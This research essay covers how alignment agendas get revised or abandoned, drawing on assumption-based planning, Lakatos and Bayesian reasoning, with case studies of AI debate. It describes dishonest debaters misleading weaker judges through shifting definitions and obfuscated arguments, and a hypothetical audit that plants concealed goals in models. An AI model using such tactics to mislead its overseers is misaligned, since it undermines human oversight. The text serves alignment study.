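# How alignment research agendas are revised or dropped, and whether the criteria were set in advance

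## What a research agenda assumes, and what a signpost is

*Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Google DeepMind team tested its favoured tool for reading the internals of language models, the sparse autoencoder, on detecting harmful requests. A much simpler classifier did better, and the team then cut back its work on the tool and took up other projects. What would the team have had to write down beforehand for that to count as a planned decision?

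The team works on AI alignment, which is the problem of making AI systems, including systems more capable than people, pursue what their developers or users intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines alignment in its glossary as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Researchers usually cannot test a method on the systems that worry them most, because those systems do not exist yet. They work on today's models and bet that the results will also hold for those later systems.

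A research agenda is a sustained programme of work on one approach to alignment, with a stated reason to expect that it will help. People in the field call that reason a theory of change, meaning the chain of steps that leads from the work to a safer outcome. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* sorts the field into agendas and gives a short theory of change for many of them. The one for "iterative alignment", the standard practice of adjusting a model by correcting its outputs, consists almost entirely of assumptions. These include that language models might scale to general intelligence, that progress is fairly smooth, that deceiving people without practice is hard for a model, and that training for wanted behaviour also removes unwanted behaviour.

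Three other approaches recur in the cases that follow. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal computations. Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual research on agency, reasoning and goals, which aims to make alignment problems precise. In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do, and the hope is that the true answer is easier to defend. In interpretability, the computations may be too hard to understand; in agent foundations, the theory may not be ready in time; and in debate, the judge may be persuaded by the cleverer argument instead of the true one.

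Some groups do put their assumptions on paper. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out five that underpin Google DeepMind's alignment agenda:

- developers will go on building frontier AI within the current paradigm;
- capabilities will not stop at the human level;
- the timeline is uncertain;
- AI that automates research could speed up its own development;
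- capabilities will not jump suddenly while computing power and research effort grow gradually.

They also explain how each assumption affects the plan. Because they find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, they favour measures that engineers can add to the current training process at short notice. Because they expect no sudden jumps in capability, they rely on testing as models improve to catch their own mistakes. Outsiders have less information about other organisations' plans. Arb Research's entry for OpenAI, for example, lists its public alignment agenda as "None" and points to one researcher's personal views.

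### The five steps of assumption-based planning

Around 1990, researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, developed a method for handling such assumptions. They did so for the US Army's Training and Doctrine Command, which was trying to plan doctrine up to 30 years ahead in an exercise called Army 21. Planners had usually extended current trends into one likely future. Dewar, Builder and colleagues argued in *Assumption-Based Planning* (1993) that trends lose their predictive power when the future is very uncertain, and that the collapse of the Soviet empire had made even the near future this uncertain. They proposed starting instead from the assumptions under an existing plan. Dewar restated the method for planners of every kind in a 2002 book with the same title.

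A hypothetical alignment agenda illustrates the five steps. Suppose six researchers have three years to build a tool that an auditor can use to check whether a language model is concealing a goal. The tool would do this by reading the model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it runs.

Dewar and colleagues define an assumption as an assertion about some characteristic of the future that underlies an organisation's current operations or plans. Researchers who look for a model's concealed goals in its activations would probably list three assumptions, that a concealed goal leaves a readable trace in the activations, that a tool which works on small models will work on large ones, and that AI companies will let auditors see their models' internals. They might well forget a fourth, that questioning the model in ordinary conversation would find the goal less often. Dewar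 and colleagues found 23 assumptions behind the Army's draft doctrine, 15 explicit and eight implicit. In the sample they printed, they judged that only the implicit ones arguably mattered to the plan, which suggests that the assumptions people forget deserve the most attention.

They advise looking for hidden assumptions in a plan's choices. A promise to produce the highest-quality soldiers reveals nothing, since no army would plan for the opposite, but a decision to stress attack over defence points to some belief about future wars. The method failed when they tried it on an Army wish list drawn up without regard to cost, because a plan reveals little until someone has made the hard trade-offs. An alignment agenda that promises rigorous work on every important problem has the same defect. The invented agenda reveals more, because its researchers have chosen activations over conversation.

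The planner picks out the assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would force a significant change in the plan. An assumption can be important without being load-bearing. The Army cared a great deal about fighting alongside allies, but its doctrine would have stayed the same if it had fought alone, so the assumption that it would have allies was not load-bearing. An assumption is vulnerable if some plausible event could overturn it within the planning horizon. Dewar and colleagues point out that without a horizon, every assumption is vulnerable.

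The invented agenda depends on AI systems still being neural networks with activations to record, but three years is probably too short for that to change. The researchers may also assume that a certain freely available model will stay popular for experiments. It could fall out of use next month, but the agenda doesn't depend on it because they would switch to another model. Three assumptions are both essential to the agenda and could fail within three years: that the tool will work on large models, that it will work better than conversation, and that companies will grant access.

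A signpost is an event or threshold that, when observed, shows that a vulnerable assumption is broken or dangerously weak. Dewar and colleagues ask that signposts be unambiguous and genuine, and they admit that the first is hard. In one future they imagined, the United Nations replaced the United States as the world's policeman. A single UN intervention would not establish that, and they doubted that even seven in a row would be unambiguous, so someone has to judge how many are enough.

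The invented agenda can do better, because its researchers can run an experiment. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes one: train a model to have a known hidden goal, then have researchers who do not know the goal try to extract it. Suppose the team prepares 20 large models this way. One group of auditors gets the tool, and a second group can only talk to the models. The signpost is reached if the group with the tool finds fewer than five more goals than the group without it. Five is somewhat arbitrary, but setting a number in advance prevents a researcher who is fond of the tool from calling a score of 12 to 11 promising. The people who built the tool should not pick the 20 models, because whether the result can be trusted depends partly on that choice.

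**Shaping actions** are meant to keep an assumption from failing. Dewar's example is booking a table. The researchers could sign an access agreement with a company now and start work on large models in the first year instead of the third.

**Hedging actions** prepare for the case in which the assumption fails anyway. In Dewar's example of an unreliable car, taking it to the repair shop is shaping, and arranging another way to reach the restaurant is hedging. To find good hedges, Dewar and colleagues recommend treating the failure as certain, describing the world in which it has happened, and planning again from there. If the researchers imagine that the tool has lost to plain conversation, they will probably wish they had done two things that take little effort to arrange at the start: had one of the six study conversational auditing throughout, and built their test models so that any method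 could use them.

Hedging against a failure can help cause it. Dewar and colleagues give the example of facing a wild animal, where backing away to get a head start may provoke an attack that standing your ground might have prevented. A research group that openly prepares to drop its agenda could likewise lose recruits, or a company's willingness to grant access, and so make the agenda more likely to fail.

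Dewar concedes that it is difficult to measure directly how many surprises the method has prevented. His evidence is indirect, chiefly that planners are often amazed at the assumptions it turns up. In one example, from late 2000, his team pointed out to a manufacturing company that its plans seemed to rely on the economic boom continuing. The head of planning agreed that they should think about a downturn, but the market fell before the company had properly done so. The company was "not entirely prepared", even though the team had found the right assumption. Dewar and colleagues had also acknowledged in 1993 that following a single plan over time cannot prove a planning method unless a competing plan runs in parallel. Their own test was whether planners found the method useful, which is thin support for a claim that it improves results. But this does not count against using the method's vocabulary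 to describe what research groups wrote down and what they left out.

### From a signpost to a stopping decision

A signpost shows that some action is needed, but not which one. An abandonment criterion adds a decision to the signpost by stating that the work will stop or shrink if a particular result is observed by a set date. For the invented agenda, it might state that four of the six researchers will move to conversational auditing if the tool's lead is below five goals on 30 June of the second year. It is an advance criterion if the group recorded it before anyone knew the result.

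Many AI companies have already published frontier safety frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes these as typically built from if-then commitments, in which the company takes specified safety or security measures when a model reaches a predefined threshold. An abandonment criterion has the same form, but it applies to the group's own research rather than to what a model can do.

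Five questions follow, and each later case has to answer them:

1. Did the group write the assumption down?
2. Did it name an observation that would tell against the assumption?
3. Did it set a threshold, so that others could agree on whether the observation had occurred?
4. Did it set a date?
5. Did it state what it would do as a result?

Google DeepMind's agenda of April 2025 answers some of these questions better than others. It does very well on the first. On the second, Shah and colleagues write that their assumption about the current paradigm would be false if progress slowed to "an indefinite crawl" before AI became capable of severe harm, or if a new paradigm took over. They don't say how many months without progress would count as a crawl. They assess the evidence through 2030 but set no date to review their forecast. On the consequences, they write that some revisions to their assumptions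 and approach may be appropriate in the future.

Another passage comes closer to a signpost. Shah and colleagues set aside the risk that a model's goals drift as it learns during use, because models were still weak at that kind of learning, but they advise monitoring it. They mention a benchmark that tests the skill, ARC-AGI, but don't give a score at which the risk would come back into scope, which a full signpost would need.

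A decision can be right even if the answer to all five questions is "no". A group can choose well on the spot, or choose badly by following a poor criterion. The record matters because anyone who already knows the result can set the bar to suit the verdict they prefer, often without noticing. Arguably, some research cannot meet the standard at all. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that it is nearly impossible to identify a theory of change in advance for the most important breakthroughs, and invited readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying. The argument has force against the second and third questions, since someone exploring may not know what failure would look like. It is weaker against the fourth, because Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers set a time limit at the outset even for curiosity-driven projects, ideally about two weeks, and then look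 for objective evidence that the work has led somewhere.

Answering the fifth question requires more precise terms than "stop" and "continue". A group drops an agenda when it ends the work. It reduces an agenda when it moves most people or money elsewhere but continues some of the work. Smith and colleagues did this when they kept sparse autoencoders as one tool among others and wrote that they were not committing to giving up on them. A group changes its goal when it decides that the original goal was wrong or unachievable. For example, the group that invented the activation-reading tool would change its goal if it gave up on identifying concealed goals and tried only to flag suspicious conversations. All three are pivots, or changes in a group's main line of work.

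Repair is different because it leaves the main line in place. For example, the researchers decide that they trained the tool on the wrong data, retrain it and run the test again. This is often the right response, since a first version can fail for mundane reasons. But it is also the easiest way to avoid an abandonment criterion, because there is nearly always something left to fix. A criterion therefore has to specify in advance how many repairs the group may make before the result counts. If an exploratory project reaches its time limit with nothing to show, Google DeepMind's rule allows one extension, which has its own time limit.

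## When a bad result justifies giving up: the theory

A research group that gets a bad result can nearly always find something to repair, and sometimes it should. Researchers can't test a hypothesis on its own, because to get a prediction from it they have to add assumptions about the instruments, the materials and the surroundings. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of those assumptions is false, but the failure doesn't show which. Philosophers of science call this the Duhem-Quine problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine.

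The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* recounts one of Duhem's own examples. Physicists disagreed about whether light was a stream of particles or a wave. The particle theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory implied the reverse. Foucault compared the two speeds and found that light travels faster in air. Duhem argued that this result refuted a whole system of optics rather than the hypothesis that light consists of particles, and that physicists could have kept that hypothesis by changing something else in the system.

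The philosopher Imre Lakatos gives a more everyday example in *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*. A thread is supposed to break under any weight above one pound, but it holds when someone hangs two pounds on it. A defender of the theory could say that a magnet in the ceiling is pulling the weight up, that the thread got damp and damp threads are stronger, that the scales were wrong, or that the thread did break and the assistants failed to see it because they disliked the professor's politics. A determined defender could even call it a "superthread" and declare that superthreads never break. Some of these excuses are worth checking and others are silly, but none of them can be ruled out by logic alone.

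So repair is always possible. Lakatos grants that this is trivially true, but he rejects the stronger claim that there is no rational way to choose among the repairs. *Duhem's problem revisited* (Dietrich and Honenberger, 2020) similarly argues that logic alone cannot show which assumption is wrong, but that further evidence about each assumption can justify suspecting one more than another.

It is still easy to choose wrongly. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and proposed an unseen planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. Astronomers also tried to explain Mercury's unexpected orbit with an unseen planet, which they called Vulcan, but it does not exist. Einstein's general theory of relativity later explained the orbit.

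### Three places to put the blame

Suppose that the invented team with the activation-reading tool now runs its test on the 20 models. Auditors with the tool find 19 of the hidden goals, and auditors without it find 17, so the lead is two instead of the required five. Three things could have gone wrong:

- The core idea is false. Concealed goals leave no readable trace in the activations, and the auditors got their 19 some other way.
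- The implementation is poor. The traces are there, but this tool misses most of them, perhaps because the team trained it on too little data.
- The test is poor. The tool works, but the team trained the goals in so crudely that the models gave them away in conversation.

A false core idea is a reason to drop the agenda, a poor implementation is a reason to fix the tool, and a poor test is a reason to run a better one before drawing conclusions.

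The team can partly tell these apart by changing one component at a time. It could plant a trace in a model's activations by hand and see whether the tool detects it. If it doesn't, the tool is broken, regardless of whether the core idea about concealed goals is right. The team could also repeat the comparison on models whose secrets long questioning has failed to reveal. But it cannot isolate the core idea, because every experiment on that idea also depends on a tool and a test, so doubt about it has to build up indirectly, as good tools fail on good tests.

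### Progress, degeneration and the missing time limit

Lakatos thought scientists were often right to protect a core idea from bad results. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains, he judged whole research programmes, each a series of theories that share a "hard core" of central claims, surrounded by a "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses. When a prediction fails, researchers change the belt and leave the core alone. Copernicus's theory, for example, implied that nearer stars should shift slightly against farther ones as the Earth orbits the Sun. Nobody saw the shift for nearly three centuries because it was too small for the telescopes of the time, and dropping the theory for that reason would have been a serious mistake.

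This protection has to have some limit. Lakatos calls a programme progressive if its new versions keep predicting novel facts and some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if its new versions only explain results after the event, or if they predict novel facts but come from patching rather than a coherent plan. Newton's theory was a progressive example. Halley used it to predict when and where a comet would return, and it did. Marxism was a degenerating one. It predicted that the working class would sink into poverty and that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrialised society. When neither happened, Marxists invented hypotheses to explain both failures.

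The activation-reading team could apply this to its own explanations for a bad result. Suppose it decides that the tool did badly because brief training leaves only a faint trace of a goal. That is a legitimate repair if the team predicts, before testing, that the tool will do much better on goals from longer training, and the prediction holds. If the tool does no better and the team then blames the size of the models, and then the wording of the goals, the agenda is degenerating.

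Even a long run of successful predictions does not prove a theory true. Lakatos admitted that resourceful researchers with some luck can defend any theory progressively for a long time, even if it is false. This should worry alignment researchers more than it worried him, because a talented group could publish many confirmed predictions about what happens inside language models and still be wrong that its tool will expose a model's hidden goal.

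Paul Feyerabend argued in *Consolations for the Specialist* that a verdict of degeneration has practical force only if it comes with a time limit, because what looks like decline may be the beginning of a much longer advance. But setting a limit opens Lakatos to the complaint he had made against philosophers who reject a theory at its first refutation: "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?"

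Lakatos replied that Feyerabend had confused appraising a programme with advising people what to do about it. In his view, a scientist may rationally stay with a degenerating programme, even after a rival has overtaken it, as long as he doesn't deny its poor public record or deceive himself about the risk. Lakatos did, however, advise journal editors to refuse to publish such scientists' papers and research foundations to refuse them money.

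The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares appraisal without advice to a police force that can call people criminals but can never arrest anyone, and treats a good answer to Feyerabend as an open problem. The comparison is a little unfair to Lakatos, who wanted funding cut off, but cutting it off revives Feyerabend's worry because programmes do recover. In the 1970s Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's active encouragement, argued that the attempt to explain group differences in IQ scores by environment was degenerating. Thirteen years later, researchers discovered the Flynn effect, in which children and grandchildren scored far higher than their parents and grandparents, which heredity could not explain. The environmental programme took the lead, though a foundation acting on Urbach's verdict would already have defunded it.

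An alignment group cannot use Lakatos's way out, because the people who appraise its agenda also decide who works on it next year. But it has a deadline, which Copernicus's followers did not. Google DeepMind's agenda of April 2025 treats powerful AI by 2030 as plausible, and a theory that succeeds in 2040 would be too late for that. The group can therefore answer the question "why not wait a little longer?", because waiting uses up time it could spend on something else. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how likely the core idea still is to be right and how good the alternative is, and a group can put rough numbers on both.

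### How many failures are enough

Bayes's theorem is the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Mayo (1996), in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, reports that Bayesian philosophers, Howson and Urbach among them, believe that it answers the questions Lakatos left open. The arithmetic is simplest with odds, meaning the chance that an idea is true divided by the chance that it is false:

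new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if the idea is true ÷ chance of the result if it is false)

The numbers in this example are invented. A team starts by giving its core idea a 50% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 1. If the idea is true, a test will still fail 30% of the time, because the tool or the test may be poor. If the idea is false, a test will fail 80% of the time and pass by luck the other 20%. Each independent failure therefore multiplies the odds by 30/80, or 0.375. The chance that the core idea is true falls to 27% after one failure, 12% after two, and 5% after three.

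The team can also work out what probably caused the failure. Suppose the tool has a 20% chance of being broken, the test has an independent 12.5% chance, and either fault is enough to make a true idea fail. Together these make up the 30%. After one failure, there is a 73% chance that the core idea is false, an 18% chance that the idea is sound but the tool is broken, and a 9% chance that only the test is broken. Blaming only the test is therefore logically possible, but on these numbers it would be right about one time in eleven.

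These shares depend heavily on how well the alternatives explain the failure. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, worked this out for a puzzle in 19th-century astronomy. The Moon seemed to be speeding up in a way that Newton's theory could not explain, assuming that tidal friction and similar effects did not change the Earth's rotation enough to matter. Dorling guesses that a typical astronomer gave Newton's theory a 90% chance of being true and the assumption about the Earth's rotation 60%. Given the Moon's apparent speeding up, his formulas lower the theory only to 89.7% but the assumption to about 0.3%.

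Newton's theory survives even if it starts out less probable than the assumption. When Dorling swaps the figures, giving the theory 60% and the assumption 90%, the theory slips to 56% and the assumption still falls to 7%. The theory holds up because hardly any rival could explain the Moon's motion either. Dorling puts the share that could at about 2%, so giving up Newton's theory would have left astronomers almost as puzzled as before.

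The activation-reading team is in a weaker position than Newton's defenders were, because a rival view predicts its bad result. If concealed goals leave no readable trace, a tool for reading them should disappoint. Dorling thought that most of the social sciences were in this position, and that defenders of their theories could not rationally blame a bad result on other assumptions, as Newton's defenders could.

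Whether the team should leave at 27% depends on what else it could do. Suppose success is worth 10, the team will succeed if and only if the core idea is true, and the best alternative is worth 2. Continuing is then worth 10 times the probability that the core idea is true, so leaving is better once that probability falls below 20%. The team should therefore continue after one failure, when the probability is 27%, and leave after a second, which brings it below 20%.

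| Independent failures so far | Chance that the core idea is true | Value of continuing | Value of leaving | Most that one more test is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 27% | 2.7 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 5% | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0 |

The last column shows the value of waiting for information. A test is worth something only if its result could change the decision. After one failure, a second would send the team to the alternative, while a pass would raise the core idea's probability to 57%. Averaged over both outcomes, running the test raises the team's expected value from 2.7 to 3.2, so it is worth giving up as much as 0.5 to run it. Before any failures, a single test is worth nothing, because the team would continue whatever the result. After three failures, a pass would raise the core idea's probability only to 16%, still below the threshold,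 so a fourth test on its own is also worth nothing.

In the row for two failures, the team should leave if it has to choose now, but a third test is still worth running if it takes few resources, since a pass would raise the core idea's probability back to 33%. A deadline can change this. Suppose the third test takes a year and the alternative is worth only 1.5 if the team starts it a year late. Testing first then yields 1.97 on average, even if the test uses no resources, while leaving at once yields 2. The team should therefore leave, though the difference is small.

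All of this assumes that the failures are independent, and in practice they often aren't. Suppose the team runs its second test on new models but with the same tool. If the core idea is true, the tool probably caused the first failure, and a broken tool will fail again. The chance that a true idea fails the second test therefore rises from 30% to about 71%. After two failures, the probability that the core idea is true is then 25% instead of 12%, which is above the threshold, so the team should stay. If the team reruns the same test on the same data, it learns nothing, and the probability remains at 27%. A critic who points to five failed experiments should therefore say how many different tools and test sets those experiments used.

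The method's obvious weakness is that somebody has to make up the inputs. A colleague who accepts every other number but starts at 80% will still be at 36% after two independent failures, and will need a third to fall below the threshold. That colleague could reasonably argue for staying after the second failure. But if both sides have written down their numbers, they can at least see that they disagree about the starting point, not the test.

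### Setting the criterion before or after the result

Lakatos would have objected to setting criteria in advance for abandoning a research programme. He wrote that no experiment is crucial at the time it is performed, "let alone before", and that scientists can be wise only after the event. Historians call an experiment crucial later, once one programme has beaten another.

Lakatos's own standard still requires a dated record of what a group expected. The Copernicans predicted the phases of Venus, while followers of the rival astronomer Tycho Brahe could only explain them once they were known. Lakatos thought this difference mattered a great deal, and that some disputes over who came first were about the merits of a programme and not just vanity.

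The Bayesian example shows what can go wrong without an estimate recorded in advance. The team said beforehand that a true idea would fail the test 30% of the time. After a failure, someone who loves the tool may feel that the test was always very hard, and that a true idea would have failed it 70% of the time. That raises the probability that the core idea is true from 27% to 47%. A rival who wants the team's budget may insist that a true idea would have failed only 10% of the time, which lowers the probability to 11% and gives a reason to stop. Having the 30% on record makes both changes harder to justify.

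The argument against holding a team to criteria set in advance is that a team knows least about its test before running it. Before anyone had audited a model, the activation-reading team decided that auditors with the tool had to find at least five more goals than auditors without it. The auditors without the tool then found 17 of the 20 goals, which left a maximum possible lead of three, so the tool would have missed the target even if it had worked perfectly. On this view, moving four of the six researchers because of that result would mean following a rule after learning that it measured the wrong thing.

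Bayes's theorem supports this objection, since it requires a reasoner to use everything they know. A perfect reasoner would weigh each result as it came in and would not need an advance criterion. People may need one, because experiments on their reluctance to stop give some reason to doubt that a group will weigh bad news about its own work evenly. The criterion should therefore carry the most weight when the test is familiar and the group has staked a lot on the outcome, and less in the first months of a new line of work, when nobody yet knows what a fair test would look like.

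The activation-reading team still can't conclude that its agenda is healthy. The models may have been too easy a test. Or conversation may be so good at finding concealed goals that nobody needs the tool, in which case the criterion gave the right answer for an unforeseen reason.

The team can override the criterion openly if it publishes the criterion as it originally stood and states that the result met it. Lakatos similarly held that the scores of rival programmes must be on public display at all times, but that there must also be a way to appeal against a verdict.

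The team would then have to explain what it had learned, when it learned it, and whether it now blames the tool or the test. The best reasons are those someone could have given without knowing how the tool did. Here the team has a fairly good case, because the 17 goals in the other group were enough to show that the test could not produce a lead of five. The auditors' being tired that week would be a much worse reason if nobody had mentioned it until the scores came in.

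The team would also have to make a new prediction. For instance, it might predict a lead of at least five on 20 new models that have kept their goals through a full day of questioning, set a date, and promise not to appeal a second time. Someone outside the team should decide whether to allow the appeal. The team should also state what other work the delay would displace, because four researchers who spend another six months on the tool can't spend that time on conversational auditing.

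## Early experiments that changed agendas: debate, adversarial training and unsupervised truth-finding

In the second half of 2019, researchers at OpenAI tested AI debate with human debaters. They wrote down a target score and described what a negative result would look like. About a year later, they had a negative result. Other groups have been repairing the method since. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, missed its own target in 2022 and moved on to other work.

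### How debate is supposed to help a weaker judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using debate to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. The debaters take turns making short statements, a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner.

In a debate, the judge does not have to understand the whole problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large software change that one debater writes and the other reviews. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value. The first debater defends it by tracing through the function, the reviewer objects to a step that uses an outside library, and the disagreement comes down to which version of the library is installed. A person can check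 that quickly without reading the rest of the code.

In a recursive debate, the debaters break a claim into subclaims, pick one they disagree about, and repeat until they reach one the judge can settle. This works only if the honest debater can tell which subclaim is false.

Irving and colleagues supported the idea with a result from computational complexity theory. If both debaters play optimally, a judge with little time can correctly answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. But the result assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, which no real debater has. Debate in practice therefore depended on the assumption that an honest debater with limited power could still find the flaw in a dishonest argument.

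### OpenAI's experiments with human debaters

*Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how the OpenAI team used human experts as stand-ins for very capable AI systems. One debater defended the right answer to a physics puzzle and was honest throughout, the other defended a wrong answer, and a non-expert judge had to pick between them. In one puzzle, debaters argued over whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The team avoided puzzles with much formal mathematics because it was already fairly confident that debate would work there.

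The team first planned to show debate transcripts to large numbers of online workers. The baselines for their accuracy would be their guesses before reading anything and their answers after reading a single explanation. The workers rushed, so the team switched to smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters. Even when these judges spent about an hour on a debate, the method did not work reliably.

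The team then set a harder target, which required judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most 10 minutes to read the debate and decide. A small but statistically significant gain would not have been enough, because in theory honesty should have a large and systematic advantage. The harder target also made testing faster, since the team did not need hundreds of judgements to see whether a debate had gone badly.

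Barnes and colleagues also said what would count as a negative result. Ideally it would be a clearly defined problem showing that debate is impossible for some class of questions. Failing that, it could be a single question on which one dishonest strategy reliably wins.

Dishonest debaters soon found ways to win. In one debate about an iceberg with air trapped inside, the dishonest side argued that the iceberg's displacement increases when the air escapes, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air together. One step of the argument was true under the first meaning and the other under the second, and the debater switched meanings depending on which step was challenged.

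The team responded by adding cross-examination, which lets the honest debater question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy does not know how the argument has gone since, so an opponent that keeps changing definitions will contradict itself. Human debaters cannot be copied the way an AI system can, so they had to approximate this, for example by bringing in a teammate who had seen only the early rounds. In theory, cross-examination extended the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, which is thought to be larger.

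By the end of 2020, the team had found eight problems with the rules of debate and had fixes for all but the eighth.

### A flaw that neither side can locate

In December 2020 Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem*, reported that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to find. One of their examples, slightly simplified below, uses prime numbers.

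The question is whether an enormous number is prime. It is the product of two different large primes, so the answer is no. Both debaters know the answer, because fast tests can show that a number is not prime without revealing its factors. But the number is so large that neither debater can find its factors.

The dishonest debater says that the number is prime. If it were not, it would have a factor between 2 and its square root. The debater divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root into ten ranges and claims separately that each range contains no factor.

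The reasoning is valid, and nine of the ten claims are true. The honest debater has to challenge the false one but can only guess which it is. The dishonest debater then divides the chosen range into ten smaller ones and makes the same claim about each. The honest debater has to guess again. After three rounds, the chance that the honest debater has guessed right every time is 1 in 1,000.

The honest debater could offer a better argument by proving that the fast test for primes is reliable. But the opponent can reply that the proof must contain a mistake that is hard to locate. The judge now has two long arguments. In each, every step that anyone checks looks fine, and the other side insists that one of the unchecked steps is wrong.

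Barnes and Christiano did not think this particular trick would fool a judge, because an honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than testing for primes, so failing to find a factor proves very little. They were more worried about the physics puzzles. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could do the same thing with every one they had been studying, and there the bad arguments looked much like the good ones.

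In their general recipe, a debater defending a false answer picks a related statement that has about a 50% chance of being true and would support the answer if it were. The debater then claims both that the statement is true and that it implies the answer. In the formal version, exactly one of these two claims is false, and neither debater knows which. Splitting each claim again in the same way gives four claims, and after ten rounds there are 1,024, still with only one false.

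Honest arguments were often just as unwieldy. In one of Barnes and Christiano's examples, the honest side had needed about 30 subclaims with less than half the argument written out. For the honest side to win, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about individual subclaims, a requirement Barnes and Christiano called probably unreasonable.

The team had hoped that debate could verify anything supported by a long argument made of steps a person could understand. Barnes and Christiano now thought it could verify only arguments short enough for a random search to find the flaw, or robust enough to survive several flaws. They believed that many important decisions could not be justified by either kind of argument. Years earlier, Irving and others had raised the theoretical possibility of arguments whose flaws were too hard to find. The new finding was that people could frequently construct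 such arguments in ordinary language.

They concluded that theory or machine learning experiments would probably be better ways to study the problem than more debates between people. They had also begun to think about "learning the prior", a method for trusting what a model has picked up from data when no step-by-step argument can justify it. The following April, the podcast AXRP (2021) still interviewed Barnes about debate, along with ways to augment it.

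The team does fairly well on the five questions. It had written down the assumption, and had warned in its account of the 2019 work that debaters might be unable to find a flaw in a very long computation. It had also said what would count against debate and set a threshold. These were advance criteria for the 2020 work, although the team adopted the 90% target only after its first debates had gone badly. It set no date, and no limit on how many times it would repeat its stated procedure after a failure, which was to identify the problem, design a new mechanism and run more debates. Barnes and Christiano ended the human experiments because of the clearly defined problem the team had described in advance, not because of a score below 90%.

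### Two repairs and what they assume

Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on the 2019 experiments, later co-wrote two attempts to repair debate. The first, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), dropped the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. If a task takes a million steps of reasoning, the honest debater in the simplest version of the protocol needs about 20 million steps, ignoring constant factors, and wins even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the reasoning is.

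The theorem assumes that the debaters can write out a complete argument in which a person could judge every step. This avoids obfuscation because an honest debater can check each step. But for the software change, the author would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explained in 2024 that an AI system's own reasoning can be quite short while the version a person could judge is far too long to produce. Debaters therefore still need recursion for such problems, and recursion led to the obfuscated arguments.

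The second repair, prover-estimator debate, keeps the recursion but changes the honest debater's job. One debater, Alice, breaks her claim into subclaims. The other, Bob, estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true, and no longer has to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim where she thinks Bob's probability is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. Her reward depends on how wrong he was and requires her to get the direction right.

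In the prime number debate, Bob would give each of the ten ranges a 10% chance of containing a factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she will most likely pick a range without one, and Bob will be off by only 10 percentage points. If she divides that range into ten as well, he is off by at most one point. So Alice gains very little from an argument whose flaw she cannot find herself.

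The protocol's guarantee has two halves, with different assumptions. The first is that an honest Alice can win if she can answer every subclaim she makes and her argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies of a drug show it works. If two-thirds of the studies do, ρ is 4, so a 1% chance of error in each study gives at most a 4% chance that the conclusion is wrong. For a chain of 100 steps that must all be right, ρ is 100. A 1% chance of error in each step could then make the conclusion wrong every time, if the errors never coincide.

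This makes a great difference to training because the theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of rounds of recursion. With three rounds, that minimum is 1/256 for the drug studies and 1/100,000,000 for the chain of 100 steps, and a reward as small as the second would be useless for training.

According to the second half, Bob can beat a dishonest Alice on average, even if her argument is unstable, with computing power comparable to hers. The computing power is comparable only if Alice breaks each claim into a few subclaims, because the upper bound on Bob's effort contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten.

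So the protocol errs on the side of rejecting arguments, and some true answers will lose because the only available arguments for them are too delicate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that mathematical proofs may be this delicate, and that software could check them separately.

The July 2026 version of the paper discloses that an earlier preprint of this repair had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three new co-authors found and fixed the error. In the same month, *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) proposed a related protocol that needs only one AI system to make the argument.

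### Debate with trained models

Both theorems show what the best strategies are, but not whether training will find them. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) were the first to train language models on prover-estimator debate, using questions about long reading passages. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60% with no upward trend, and Alice's behaviour hardly changed. Her subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support.

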